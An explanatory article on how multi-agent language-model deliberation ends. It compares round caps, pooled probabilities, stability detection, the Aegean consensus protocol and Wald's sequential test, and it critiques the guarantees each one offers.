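# Guaranteeing termination and explicit uncertainty in multi-agent LLM deliberation

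## What it takes to end a discussion among language models

In multi-agent deliberation, several language models answer a question together. Each agent is a running instance of a model with its own prompt and sometimes its own role, such as critic or moderator. The agents exchange written arguments, and a fixed procedure then turns their final positions into an output. Researchers mostly call this multi-agent debate, though the agents usually work on the same side. Researchers have tried it on mathematics, exam questions, medical diagnosis, text grading and policy choices.

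### The common recipe

The usual method comes from *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023). Copies of one model answered a question separately, then read one another's answers and revised their own. Most experiments used three agents and two rounds.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, write the steps out formally. At the start, agent $i$ receives the question $q$ and produces a response $g_i^0$, which contains an answer and the reasoning for it. In each later round $t$ the agent receives the question again, together with its own last response and everyone else's, and produces an update:

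$$g_i^{t} \sim l_i\big(P(q,\ \{g_j^{t-1}\}_{j \neq i},\ g_i^{t-1})\big)$$

Here $l_i$ is the model behind agent $i$, and $P$ is the prompt that combines the material. The $\sim$ means that the model samples its reply, so the same input can produce different replies. After the last round, $T$, the answer that most agents give becomes the group's answer.

Designs differ a good deal in that closing step. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies containing 151 distinct designs. In 52.3% of the designs, the agents' final positions together determine the output. In 39.1%, a separate judge model reads the debate and decides. Another 4.0% combine the two approaches, mostly by calling a judge if the agents tie or stall. Of the 97 designs with an explicit procedure for reaching the answer, 46.4% take a majority vote, 4.1% average numerical answers, and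 20.6% wait for consensus, which means that all agents, or in some systems a stated share of them, give the same answer.

A discussion that runs until consensus needs a stopping rule, applied after each round to determine whether to continue, and a fallback in case the models never agree. The fallback is usually a round cap, a fixed maximum number of rounds. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), for instance, models debating moral dilemmas stop when they agree or after four rounds, and one of the illustrated debates runs all four rounds without agreement.

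### Stopping, agreeing and being right

A multi-agent deliberation system can guarantee that the discussion will stop, that the agents will agree, or that the answer will be right, but these are separate guarantees. Computer scientists who study networks of machines that can fail have long proved termination and agreement as separate properties, and neither ensures that the agreed value is true.

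A cap on the number of rounds is enough to guarantee that a discussion ends. If $N$ agents each give a starting answer and then revise for at most $T$ rounds, the system makes at most $N(T+1)$ model calls, or nine for three agents and two rounds. This guarantee holds for any question and models of any quality, provided each call ends, which a length limit and a timeout ensure. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) criticize unmoderated debate for lacking provable termination, and they class the earlier methods they compare as stopping after a fixed number of samples or by rule of thumb. The criticism is too strong if taken literally, since a fixed limit guarantees termination. It is more convincing as an objection to arbitrary stopping, because a fixed number of rounds ends a discussion at the same point whether the agents settled long before or were still changing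 their answers.

Capping the number of rounds does not ensure that the agents agree. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents the simple task of settling on a single number between 0 and 50, with no reason to prefer any of them. Each agent started from a random number. In every round it proposed a number, gave a justification and voted to stop or continue, and the run ended when two thirds voted to stop or when 50 rounds had passed. A run succeeded if all the agents held the same number and one of them had started with it. All 600 runs without saboteurs stopped, but only 41.6% succeeded. Most of the failures were timeouts or stalled discussions, and larger groups did worse (33.3% with sixteen agents against 46.6% with four). These rates are a poor guide to the strongest models of 2026, because the models tested were small and Qwen3-14B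 succeeded far more often than Qwen3-8B (67.4% against 15.8%).

Designers can impose agreement from outside. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) adds classical filters, which are numerical rules such as discarding extreme proposals before combining the rest. These restore consensus in groups where every agent hears every other, though the agreement then comes largely from the filters.

A ballot can have a similar effect. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), agents represented different stakeholders in an ethical dilemma, and only 6% of debates reached full consensus after three rounds of plain debate. When shown a synthesis of their positions, no agent rejected it outright, but each wanted a different change, so no debate reached full consensus. The procedure then merged the changes into one proposal and allowed only "accept" or "reject". Full consensus followed in 78 of 82 debates (95.1%).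 Some of this consensus is real compromise, because the merged proposal included nearly all of the requested changes, but some may come from the narrower ballot. The 95.1% figure alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

Agents can agree on a wrong answer. Du and colleagues noted that their debates typically converged, sometimes on wrong answers that the agents then confidently affirmed. Wynn and colleagues found that agents often moved from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' responses. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, a group of one Llama 3.1 8B agent and two Mistral 7B agents scored 40.0% by majority vote before debating and 28.0% afterwards. Three GPT-4o-mini agents gained slightly, from 81.4% to 82.2%, so the effect of debate depends heavily on which models are in the group. In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) found that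 23.9% of the debates that began in disagreement ended in wrong consensus, meaning unanimous agreement on an incorrect answer.

Prakash (2026), in *From Debate to Deliberation*, describes the guarantee of one such system as "procedural, not epistemic", meaning that the process is certain to end but the result is not guaranteed to be true. Any designer can make a system stop by adding a counter that ends the discussion at a set limit. It is harder to determine what the system may claim about its answer when it stops.

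### Three agents and a close call

An agent that returns only a letter gives the system little to work with. Many designs therefore ask for stated probabilities: each agent writes out a number for every possible answer, and the numbers add up to 1. Asking works even with commercial models whose internal probabilities are out of reach. The pooled probability of an answer $y$ is then the average of what the $N$ agents state for it,

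$$P(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \pi_i(y),$$

where $\pi_i(y)$ is the probability that agent $i$ gives to $y$. Statisticians know this as the linear opinion pool, and the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces it back at least to 1961.

Suppose three agents have finished discussing a question with options A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | A |
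| Agent 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | A |
| Agent 3 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | B |
| Group | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.10 | A, by 2 to 1 |

A wins the vote 2 to 1, but its pooled probability is only about 0.03 higher than B's. The vote doesn't reflect how confident each agent is, so agent 2's 0.6 for A counts the same as 0.99 would, and agent 3's 0.8 for B counts as one ballot. If agents 1 and 2 had both stated (0.9, 0.05, 0.05), the vote would still be 2 to 1, but the pooled probabilities would be 0.63 for A and 0.30 for B, a difference that matters to anyone about to act on the result.

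The lead is fragile as well. If agent 3 moves a further 0.1 from A to B, stating (0, 0.9, 0.1), the pooled order flips to 0.47 for B and 0.43 for A while the vote stays where it was. Even the choice of average matters. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) sets the linear pool beside the logarithmic pool, which takes the geometric mean of the stated probabilities for each option and rescales the results to add up to 1. Low probabilities weigh more heavily there. On the original numbers agent 3's 0.1 for A pulls A down to 0.43, and B wins with 0.45. (Pooled probability without further qualification means the plain average.)

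Pooling can also hide disagreement. Three agents who each stated (0.47, 0.43, 0.10) would produce the same bottom row. All three would be unsure, whereas in the table two agents lean one way and a third is fairly convinced they are wrong. Only the individual rows distinguish the two cases.

### Whether the numbers deserve trust

A pooled probability of 0.47 is useful only if such numbers track how often answers are right. Calibration is the match between the two. Take ten answers that a model gives at 80% confidence. If eight are right, the confidence fits; if six are right, the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. (Ten answers are too few for a verdict, since a perfectly calibrated model would get six or fewer right about 12% of the time.)

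The Brier score, a common measure, averages the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The six right answers contribute $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ each and the four wrong ones $0.8^2 = 0.64$ each, for an average of 0.28. Stating 60% for every answer would have lowered the score to 0.24.

The gap between stated and actual success rates can be much wider in practice. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. Its mean stated chance over 87 usable problems was 61.7%, but it solved only nine (10.3%). Of the eight problems it rated between 80% and 89%, it solved three. The estimates were still informative, since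 a solved problem had a higher stated chance than an unsolved one about 71% of the time. Stated probabilities can therefore rank questions sensibly even when they are far from the actual success rates. This is a reason to use a calibration set, a batch of questions with known answers, to set a method's thresholds before applying it to new questions.

Results on more ordinary questions are mixed. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 four-option questions, and five had worse Brier scores than a guesser who picks at random and always states 25% confidence. The paper stresses that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but this is weak evidence because the two models have the same score to three decimals, 0.103. The five models that scored worse than the guesser are better evidence that accuracy and calibration do not always go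 together.

Discussion may make models more overconfident. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tracked each debater's estimate of its own chance of winning. In debates between different models, the average estimate rose from 72.9% to 83.3% by the close, though it ought to be 50% because only one side can win. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running a Ministral model on hard arithmetic problems reported a mean confidence of 98.1 out of 100 after debate but were right 14.4% of the time.

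According to *Forecast combinations*, averaging forecasts in a linear pool can reduce overconfidence, but the pool may stay overconfident if the forecasters are too similar. Language model agents are often very similar. For two of the models in *The Cost of Consensus*, in more than half of the teams, all agents reported exactly the same confidence, so averaging would not have changed it.

### Several answers, or none

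A system may also decline to name a single answer. It can return a prediction set, a list of answers built to contain the correct one at a chosen rate. Coverage is the share of questions on which the list does contain it: if the correct answer is on the list for 95 questions out of 100, coverage is 95%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) writes the requirement as

$$\Pr\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \geq 1 - \alpha,$$

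where $X$ is a new question, $Y$ its correct answer, $C(X)$ the list and $\alpha$ the tolerated miss rate, here 0.05. The probability is an average over questions. A method that succeeds on all of 80 easy questions and on 15 of 20 hard ones has 95% coverage overall and 75% where it matters most. Coverage is also cheap to get by listing every option, so the length of the lists counts too.

A group defers when it hands a question to a person instead of acting on its own answer. A group that always acts might get 75 of 100 questions right. If it instead follows a rule that defers 30 of those questions, and it gets 63 of the other 70 right, its accuracy on the questions where it acts rises to 90% and its wrong actions fall from 25 to 7, although the agents are no better at answering. A person then has 30 questions to review, 12 of which the group would have answered correctly.

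The three agents in the table can therefore produce quite different outputs depending on the rule that ends their discussion. The thresholds here are only illustrative.

| Closing rule | Output |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | A |
| Highest pooled probability | A, at 0.47 |
| Highest logarithmic pool | B, at 0.45 |
| List every option pooled at 0.30 or more | A or B |
| Act only if an option is pooled at 0.60 or more | Defer to a person |

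If the agents do not converge in time but the system must return one option, a fixed procedure makes a forced decision. Suppose A and B are two treatments, and agent 3 favours B because it alone considered an allergy. If the system returns only "A", it omits the one warning raised in the discussion, and the recipient has no cue to look further. Some systems attach a minority report, which records the rejected positions and the reasons for them.

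But leaving the answer open also has drawbacks. "A or B" is of little use to a clinician who has minutes to choose and knows less about the case than the agents do, and deferring to a person helps only if one is available and likely to do better. Agent 3 may also be wrong, and then the open answer delays a treatment that the other two had picked correctly.

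## Stopping when the answers have settled: stability detection and a consensus protocol

The natural alternative to a fixed number of rounds is to stop once the answers settle. Several studies from 2025 suggest that further rounds often do little for accuracy, so a group may not lose much by stopping.

### What extra rounds do

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe discussion with a simple model of belief change. Each agent holds a weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is, on average, that answer's share of the total weight. After each round the agent adds one unit to an answer for every agent, itself included, that has just given it:

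$$\alpha_{i,t} = \alpha_{i,t-1} + c_{i,t}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,t}$ lists agent $i$'s weights after round $t$, and $c_{i,t}$ counts the answers it has just seen.

Suppose three identical agents each start with a weight of 3 on the correct answer and 2 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each agent then adds 1 to the weight of an answer every time one of the three gives it. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are correct, so the expected new weight on the correct answer is 3 + 1.8 = 4.8 out of a total of 8, or 60% again. A single discussion may drift towards the truth or away from it, but over many discussions the drifts cancel out on average. The chance of being right is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value.

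The proof requires the average belief among the agents that agent $i$ hears to equal agent $i$'s own. This condition holds for identical agents who all hear one another, but it may fail for agents arranged in a chain or a ring, or for a mixture of different models. For mixed groups, a weaker version covers the group's combined weights if all agents hear one another and carry the same total weight.

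The optional stopping theorem, a standard theorem about martingales, extends the result to stopping rules. Even if a rule uses everything observed so far to decide when to stop, the agents' expected belief in the correct answer when it stops is the same as before they spoke. In this model, a stopping rule can therefore save money but can't make the agents better informed.

However, the model leaves out arguments. Its agents only count answers, so a sound correction has no more effect than a bare guess. Debate is supposed to help because agents read one another's reasons, and only experiments can show whether real LLMs do better than counting answers.

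Choi and colleagues compared debate among five copies of a small model with a majority vote on five initial answers. The table gives accuracy averaged over seven benchmarks, which cover subjects including arithmetic, medicine and formal logic, for debates in which every agent reads every other agent's responses.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Debate, 2 rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
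| Debate, 3 rounds | 71.1% | 67.9% |
| Debate, 5 rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote on first answers | 76.9% | 72.4% |

Voting had the highest average accuracy for both models, and accuracy fell as the debates got longer. Qwen's gap between voting and two-round debate comes almost entirely from the 100 arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without those questions, the two methods tie at about 73% for Qwen, but most of the gap remains for Llama. With three GPT-4 agents, debate and voting scored within about 1.5 points of each other on all four benchmarks tested. Debate did better in a few settings, such as medical questions put to agents with assigned professions (84.2% against 82.4%).

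Debate's earlier reputation may come partly from how researchers extracted answers. With an older extraction method, Qwen agents scored 75.3% on school mathematics with debate and 67.0% with voting. When Choi and colleagues made each agent state its answer in a fixed format, debate scored 88.7% and voting 94.0%.

The model predicts that the accuracy of individual agents stays level from round to round, and it mostly did. Qwen's accuracy barely changed on medicine, staying at about 80%, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% in the first round to 40.5% in the fifth.

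Discussion can make a group's majority vote less accurate even when each agent's accuracy stays the same. Five independent agents that are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time. If they talk until all five give the same answer, and each still has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is also right only 60% of the time, because their answers are no longer independent.

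Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate could gain if agents never gave up a correct answer. They froze each agent as soon as it was right, which requires knowing the answer. Five-round accuracy on formal logic rose from 50.0% to 68.3%. They also tested two practical substitutes, in which agents kept or adopted the previous round's majority answer. These raised Qwen's five-round average to between 75% and 76%, still below the plain vote.

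Wynn and colleagues found more harm than a neutral drift would produce. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, all ten groups they tested did worse after debate than by voting beforehand. The drops ranged from 0.8 to 8.0 points, and the smallest are within the error margins. On school mathematics, six of the ten groups improved. An agent was most likely to abandon a correct answer when none of its peers agreed with it. Telling the agents that they would receive a payoff for correct answers did not reliably reduce the harmful switches.

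Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, reply that the result depends on which models take part and what the prompts ask for. Their agents looked for mistakes in another model's responses. The score, F2, runs to 100 and gives more weight to catching mistakes than to avoiding false alarms. Over ten runs, GPT-4o-mini alone scored 81.0. In debates that aimed at consensus, it reached 82.1 with a partner of similar ability, Llama 3.1 70B (77.3 alone), but only 76.9 with the much weaker Mistral Small (62.4 alone). The stronger model often gave up a correct judgment to agree.

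Chen and colleagues attribute the loss to the push for consensus. They argue that a perfectly rational judge never does worse by seeing more of the discussion, so its error rate must rise if that push filters out disagreements that would sometimes have reversed the verdict. They therefore designed a collaborative format that has agents supply missing evidence and check quotations against the source. With GPT-4o-mini and Llama, it beat the better single model by 2.6 points, and by 2.1 with the two models' roles swapped. It also beat voting over repeated samples from the two models, which levelled off at a score of about 82. With Mistral Small as the partner, it scored 79.4, below GPT-4o-mini on its own. Debate can therefore beat voting, but the margin is small and depends on the partner.

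### Seven judges and a test for settled votes

Extra rounds cost money and bring uncertain gains, so stopping early is attractive. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) applies early stopping to agents that act as judges, for example by choosing the better of two responses to a request. Seven judges each give a verdict, then read the discussion so far and revise. The basic procedure ends when all seven agree, or with a majority vote after ten rounds, and the stability rule ends it sooner.

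The rule starts from a count. For each question in round $t$, let $S_t$ be the number of the $k = 7$ judges who are right. Over a whole benchmark these counts form a histogram, and Hu and colleagues describe it with a mixture of two Beta-Binomial distributions:

$$S_t \sim w_t\,\mathrm{BB}(k, a_1^t, b_1^t) + (1-w_t)\,\mathrm{BB}(k, a_2^t, b_2^t)$$

A Beta-Binomial distribution first draws a success rate for the question from a Beta distribution, whose shape over the values from 0 to 1 depends on $a$ and $b$. Each judge then has that chance of being right. The weight $w_t$ sets how much each of the two components contributes.

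Two components are useful because discussion tends to push groups to extremes. Suppose all seven judges are right on half of the questions and all seven are wrong on the rest. The average number of correct judges is 3.5, and a single binomial distribution with that average would wrongly predict that most questions have three or four correct judges. With two components, one curve can cover the questions that nearly all judges get right, and the other can cover those that nearly all get wrong.

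To fit the mixture, an algorithm estimates how likely each question is to belong to each component, then adjusts the curves and the weight to match. It repeats these two steps until the fit stops improving noticeably, up to a maximum of 100 passes.

The rule then compares the fitted curves of neighbouring rounds. Let $F_t(\psi)$ be the share of questions whose success rate, according to the fit for round $t$, is at most $\psi$. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest vertical gap between two such curves:

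$$D_t = \sup_{\psi \in [0,1]} \left|F_t(\psi) - F_{t-1}(\psi)\right|$$

If 40% of questions had a success rate of at most one half in round 3, and 37% did in round 4, the gap between the rounds at one half is 0.03. The discussion stops once the largest gap at any success rate stays below 0.05 for two consecutive rounds. Requiring the second round can prevent the discussion from stopping too early. With Gemini 2.0 Flash on the JudgeAnything benchmark, the largest gap fell below the threshold by round 3, but then rose again and stayed below it only from round 6.

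Although this statistic is best known from significance tests, the 0.05 here is a distance between curves. It doesn't limit the chance of stopping too early, which would require a different kind of rule. The histogram also covers a whole batch of questions, so the rule gives one stopping round for the batch. The histogram can stay the same even while individual verdicts are changing, for example if the judges go from all right to all wrong on five questions and from all wrong to all right on five others.

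The paper also offers a theorem according to which debate beats a majority vote on the first answers. It assumes that every task has one true "concept", meaning the right way to understand it. The main assumptions are:

- An agent that works from the true concept is more likely to answer correctly than one that works from any other.
- The task itself is more probable under the true concept, and no agent rules that concept out in advance.
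- Once the concept is fixed, the agents' responses are independent of one another.
- At least one first-round response fits the true concept better than any rival.

Under these assumptions, agents update by Bayes' rule. A response that fits the true concept raises every agent's belief in that concept, which makes correct answers more likely in the next round. Unlike the agents of Choi and colleagues, these agents learn from the content of a response, and the last assumption guarantees that there is something correct to learn from.

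The last step of the proof is weak. It bounds the first vote's chance of being right by the average judge's accuracy plus a correction, which the paper treats as negligible for large groups. But voting is useful because it can be much more accurate than the average judge. Seven independent judges who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 71% of the time, so the correction is already 11 points, and with more judges it approaches 40. The argument makes it plausible that individual judges improve under the stated assumptions, but it doesn't establish that debate beats the first vote.

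The experiments don't settle the matter either. Across 22 combinations of model and benchmark, debate scored higher than voting in 15, lower in six and the same in one. Only five of the gaps are larger than the reported error margins, and three of those favour voting. In the largest, Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.8% by vote and 74.0% after debate on questions about sport. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model in the study, scored higher with debate on all six benchmarks, by up to 4.1 points.

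The rule is better at saving rounds. It stopped after two to eight rounds, with accuracy at most 1.03 points lower than after all ten. But ten rounds is an easy baseline to beat, and on these tasks a fixed cap of three rounds would have saved more with almost the same accuracy. When Hu and colleagues ran Gemini with that cap, its accuracy was within about 0.6 points of the stability rule's on every benchmark, and the stability rule used four to eight rounds.

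### A majority that has to last

While Hu and colleagues watch a whole batch of questions, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) track the answers to a single question in *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*. Their protocol, Aegean, adapts methods that let networked computers agree on a value even if some of them fail.

In classical protocols such as Paxos and Raft, a value is permanent once a majority has accepted it, but language models can later change their answers. In the paper's example, three agents work on a math problem and answer 17, 17 and 13. The majority answer, 17, comes from faulty arithmetic. After reading the others' reasoning, the first agent corrects itself, and the answers become 13, 17 and 13. A system that stopped at the first majority would have returned the wrong answer.

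Aegean therefore treats an answer as stable only when at least $\alpha$ agents support it in each of $\beta$ consecutive rounds. The default for three agents is $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 2$. In the example, 17 has enough support in the first round, so the counter is 1. In the second round, 13 replaces it and the counter restarts at 1. If 13 still has two supporters in the third round, the counter reaches 2 and the system commits to 13. Depending on the task, the system decides whether two answers are the same by exact match, by a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, or by asking another model.

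The protocol runs as follows:

1. The agents elect a leader, which sends the question to everyone.
2. Each agent sends back an answer with its reasoning. The leader waits only for a quorum, which is a majority of the agents.
3. The leader sends the collected answers to all agents, and each agent writes a revised answer.
4. The leader collects a quorum of revisions and updates the counter.
5. If the counter has reached $\beta$, the leader returns the answer and cancels any calls still running. Otherwise the protocol goes back to step 3.

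If the leader fails, the agents elect another. The new leader asks a quorum of agents for the latest set of answers each holds and continues from the most recent one. Any two majorities share at least one member, so this quorum includes an agent that holds the set the last committed answer came from. The protocol ensures this by letting a leader commit to an answer from one round only after a quorum has replied in the next round.

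Ruan and colleagues prove two safety properties and one termination property. *Refinement validity* means the output is at least as good as the best first answer within some majority of the agents. *Refinement monotonicity* means that if the system outputs several answers, a later one is never worse than an earlier one. *Refinement termination* means the system eventually outputs something. All three assume that failed agents simply go silent, that a majority keeps working and that messages eventually arrive within a bounded time.

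The termination proof shows only that a working leader can always complete two rounds and would then be allowed to output an answer. It doesn't show that $\alpha$ agents will ever agree for $\beta$ rounds. Three agents with three different answers never meet the condition, and neither does a group whose majority keeps switching between 17 and 13. Berdoz and colleagues found that such stalemates do happen. In the Aegean experiments, only a cap of five rounds ensures that the protocol stops.

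Aegean is much faster than a conventional debate that waits for every agent in every round. With three commercial models, it took 8.0 seconds per problem on school mathematics, against 49.2 for the conventional debate, and 199 seconds against 544 on problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad. Much of the gain comes from not waiting for slow agents. In one set of measurements on AIME, a competition for strong school students, the fastest model needed 5.8 seconds per round and the slowest 370.6. Aegean also reduced computation, but by much less on hard problems. The conventional debate produced 4.4 times as many tokens as Aegean on school mathematics, but only 1.1 times as many on the Olympiad problems.

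Aegean was nearly as accurate as the conventional debate. It scored 97% on school mathematics, compared with 98% for the debate, and both scored 60% on AIME. On the Olympiad problems, Aegean scored 47%, the debate 49.5% and the best single model 18%. The comparison doesn't include a plain vote on the first answers, so it can't show how much of the gain over a single model came from discussion.

### Settled but wrong

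Both rules detect when agents have stopped changing their answers, so a group that agrees on a wrong answer at the start and keeps it will pass either rule almost at once. Wrong consensus isn't rare. Wang and colleagues found that almost a quarter of debates that began in disagreement ended in it.

The weight model of Choi and colleagues shows how beliefs can stabilize without any learning. Each round adds the same number of units to a growing total, so later rounds change beliefs less. In the example with three agents and starting weights of 3 and 2, a unanimous first round can shift an agent's 60% belief by as much as 23 percentage points. By the tenth round, an agent at 60% can move by at most about 5 points. Beliefs in this model always settle eventually, on average exactly where they began, so a stability rule would be satisfied every time.

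Hu and colleagues' data show that real groups can settle on right or wrong answers. After two rounds of discussion on JudgeBench, a benchmark of paired responses, the seven judges were either all right or all wrong on most questions. Both outcomes are equally stable. The fitted histogram separates them only because it counts *correct* verdicts, which requires an answer key, so nobody can compute it for new questions. A user could run the method on a calibration set and use the resulting number of rounds as a cap, but that cap would contain no information about any particular new answer.

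Hu and colleagues can reply that debate moves judges towards the truth, so a settled group is usually right. Their theory supports this if at least one judge starts on the right track and the judges don't share the same bias. Those conditions are least likely to hold on the questions where a warning would be most useful. The steady gains with Gemini are better support, but they are averages and so are little help in deciding which settled verdicts to trust.

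Ruan and colleagues reply more directly, because their safety properties concern the quality of answers. Validity and monotonicity both assume that an agent that reads a set of solutions produces a new one at least as good as the best of them. If that were true, lasting agreement would be a good sign. Ruan and colleagues tested the assumption by having a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, and a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, exchange answers and reasoning.

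| | Llama, before | Llama, after | DeepSeek-R1, before | DeepSeek-R1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 88% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| MMLU | 43% | 79% | 62% | 63% |
| AIME | 3% | 54.4% | 70% | 72% |

Ruan and colleagues read these results as confirmation, since the weaker model improved a great deal and the stronger one held steady. The results do show that exchanging reasons can help, which the weight model rules out, but they also contradict the assumption as stated. On AIME, Llama read solutions from a model that was right 70% of the time. If Llama had always matched the best solution available to it, it would have scored at least 70%, but it scored 54.4%. The switches from correct to incorrect answers that Wynn and colleagues recorded are further counterexamples. The proofs are valid only for agents that never abandon a correct answer, so they don't apply to these agents.

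Their best evidence comes from varying $\beta$. On school mathematics, stopping at the first majority ($\beta = 1$) gave 85% accuracy, while requiring a second round of support gave about 98%. Waiting for a third or fourth round took longer and didn't improve accuracy. So persistence is some evidence of correctness, since requiring it removes majorities that break up as soon as the agents compare their reasoning. It can't remove errors that survive the comparison, and requiring wider agreement didn't help with those. With five models on Olympiad problems, accuracy was about 43% whether the rule required three, four or all five to agree.

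Both papers can defend only the claim that, on their benchmarks, further discussion would have changed overall accuracy very little. That is useful to someone paying for the model calls, but anyone acting on the answer also needs to know how likely it is to be wrong, which neither system reports. If the two agents who answered 17 had repeated their faulty arithmetic for one more round, Aegean would have returned 17, with no sign that the third agent had found 13.

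## A sequential statistical test as the stopping rule

A stability rule can end a discussion, but it doesn't limit the chance of ending it too early. Sequential statistical tests, which date from the 1940s, can limit that kind of error. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Morandi, 2026) applies this approach to language models.

### Wald's test

During the Second World War, the standard way to compare two projectile designs was to fix the number of firings in advance, such as 1,000. As QuantEcon's *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts, a US Navy captain objected that an experienced officer could often tell which design was better much sooner. The statistician Abraham Wald solved the problem with the sequential probability ratio test, which he published in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

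The test compares two hypotheses, each of which predicts how often different observations occur. After every observation, the user calculates how much better one hypothesis fits the data so far than the other, and stops sampling once the difference is large enough. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average. The proof applies to independent observations that all come from the same distribution.

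### From a judge's score to a decision

In Morandi's version, the observation from each round of debate is a consensus score between 0 and 1. A separate language model, the judge, assigns the score after reading the agents' latest positions. The test compares the hypothesis that the agents have not converged, $H_0$, with the hypothesis that they have, $H_1$. Each hypothesis has its own Beta distribution, $f_0$ or $f_1$, which is fitted to a calibration set and gives the relative frequency of every possible score.

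The system keeps a running total, the log-likelihood ratio:

$$\Lambda_R = \sum_{r=1}^{R} \log\frac{f_1(s_r)}{f_0(s_r)}$$

Here $s_r$ is the score in round $r$. A score that is more common among converged groups raises the total, and one that is more common among divided groups lowers it. The two boundaries depend on the error rates the user is willing to accept. With $\alpha$ as the target for declaring consensus when $H_0$ is true, and $\beta$ as the target for the opposite mistake, they are

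$$A = \log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}, \qquad B = \log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}.$$

If the total reaches $A$, the debate ends with the label "consensus". If it falls to $B$, the debate ends with "no consensus". If neither happens within the maximum number of rounds, usually eight, the debate ends with "capped".

One of Morandi's examples models the scores of groups that have not converged as Beta(3.5, 6), with a mean of 0.37, and the scores of groups that have converged as Beta(6, 3), with a mean of 0.67. Error targets of 5% put the boundaries at ±2.94, so the test stops once the scores are 19 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

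| Scores | Added to the total | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 4.71 | Consensus in round 1 |
| 0.20 | −3.93 | No consensus in round 1 |
| 0.60, then 0.70 | 0.89, then 2.14 | Consensus in round 2 |
| 0.50 in every round | −0.23 each time | Capped after round 8, at −1.84 |

A score of 0.60 is about 2.4 times as likely from a converged group as from a divided one, which isn't enough to stop. The next score, 0.70, raises the total to just over 3.

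The system always returns an answer, normally the one most agents gave, along with the label showing how the debate ended. For debates that end without consensus, Morandi also built a prototype report that states the smallest claim in dispute, which agents took which side, what information might settle the matter, and whether to pass the question to a stronger model or a person.

### What the 5% covers

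Morandi gives the error limits as exactly $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which is slightly too strong. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that the usual boundaries ensure only that the two error rates add up to at most $\alpha + \beta$ and that neither exceeds its target by much. With 5% targets, each rate is at most 5.3%. Boundaries of $\log(1/\alpha)$ and $\log\beta$ would make the limits strict, which here means moving the boundaries from $\pm 2.94$ to $\pm 3.00$.

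The test usually makes fewer errors than its targets allow, because the total tends to jump well past a boundary. For example, a first score of 0.85 raises the total to 4.71, though the boundary is only 2.94. In a QuantEcon simulation with other Beta curves and a 5% target, the actual error rate was 1.2%.

With three agents, a judge and a cap of eight rounds, the system makes at most 32 calls. The cap doesn't make false declarations of consensus more common, as long as debates that reach the cap keep their own label.

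If a test wrongly declares consensus in 5% of unconverged debates, the share of its declared consensuses that are false still depends on how often debates converge. Suppose 200 of 1,000 debates have not converged, and the test errs 5% of the time on both converged and unconverged debates. It declares 10 false consensuses and 760 true ones, so 1.3% are false. If 800 of the 1,000 have not converged, it declares 40 false and 190 true, so 17% are false. The user would need to know how often debates converge to work out how likely a declared consensus is to be false. *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (2026) instead limits the chance of acting on a wrong answer.

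### When one round repeats another

The guarantees also require independent scores, but scores in a debate aren't independent because the agents have read one another's answers by round two. If nobody changes position, the judge will probably give a similar score again. If it gives 0.60 four times, the total reaches 3.58 and the test returns consensus, although the last three rounds contain no new evidence.

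Morandi simulated the penalty by drawing correlated scores from the two curves above. A correlation of 0 means each score is independent of the previous one, and 1 would mean every score is the same.

| Correlation between rounds | False consensus | False "no consensus" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.2 | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 0.41 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 0.6 | 6.5% | 7.2% |

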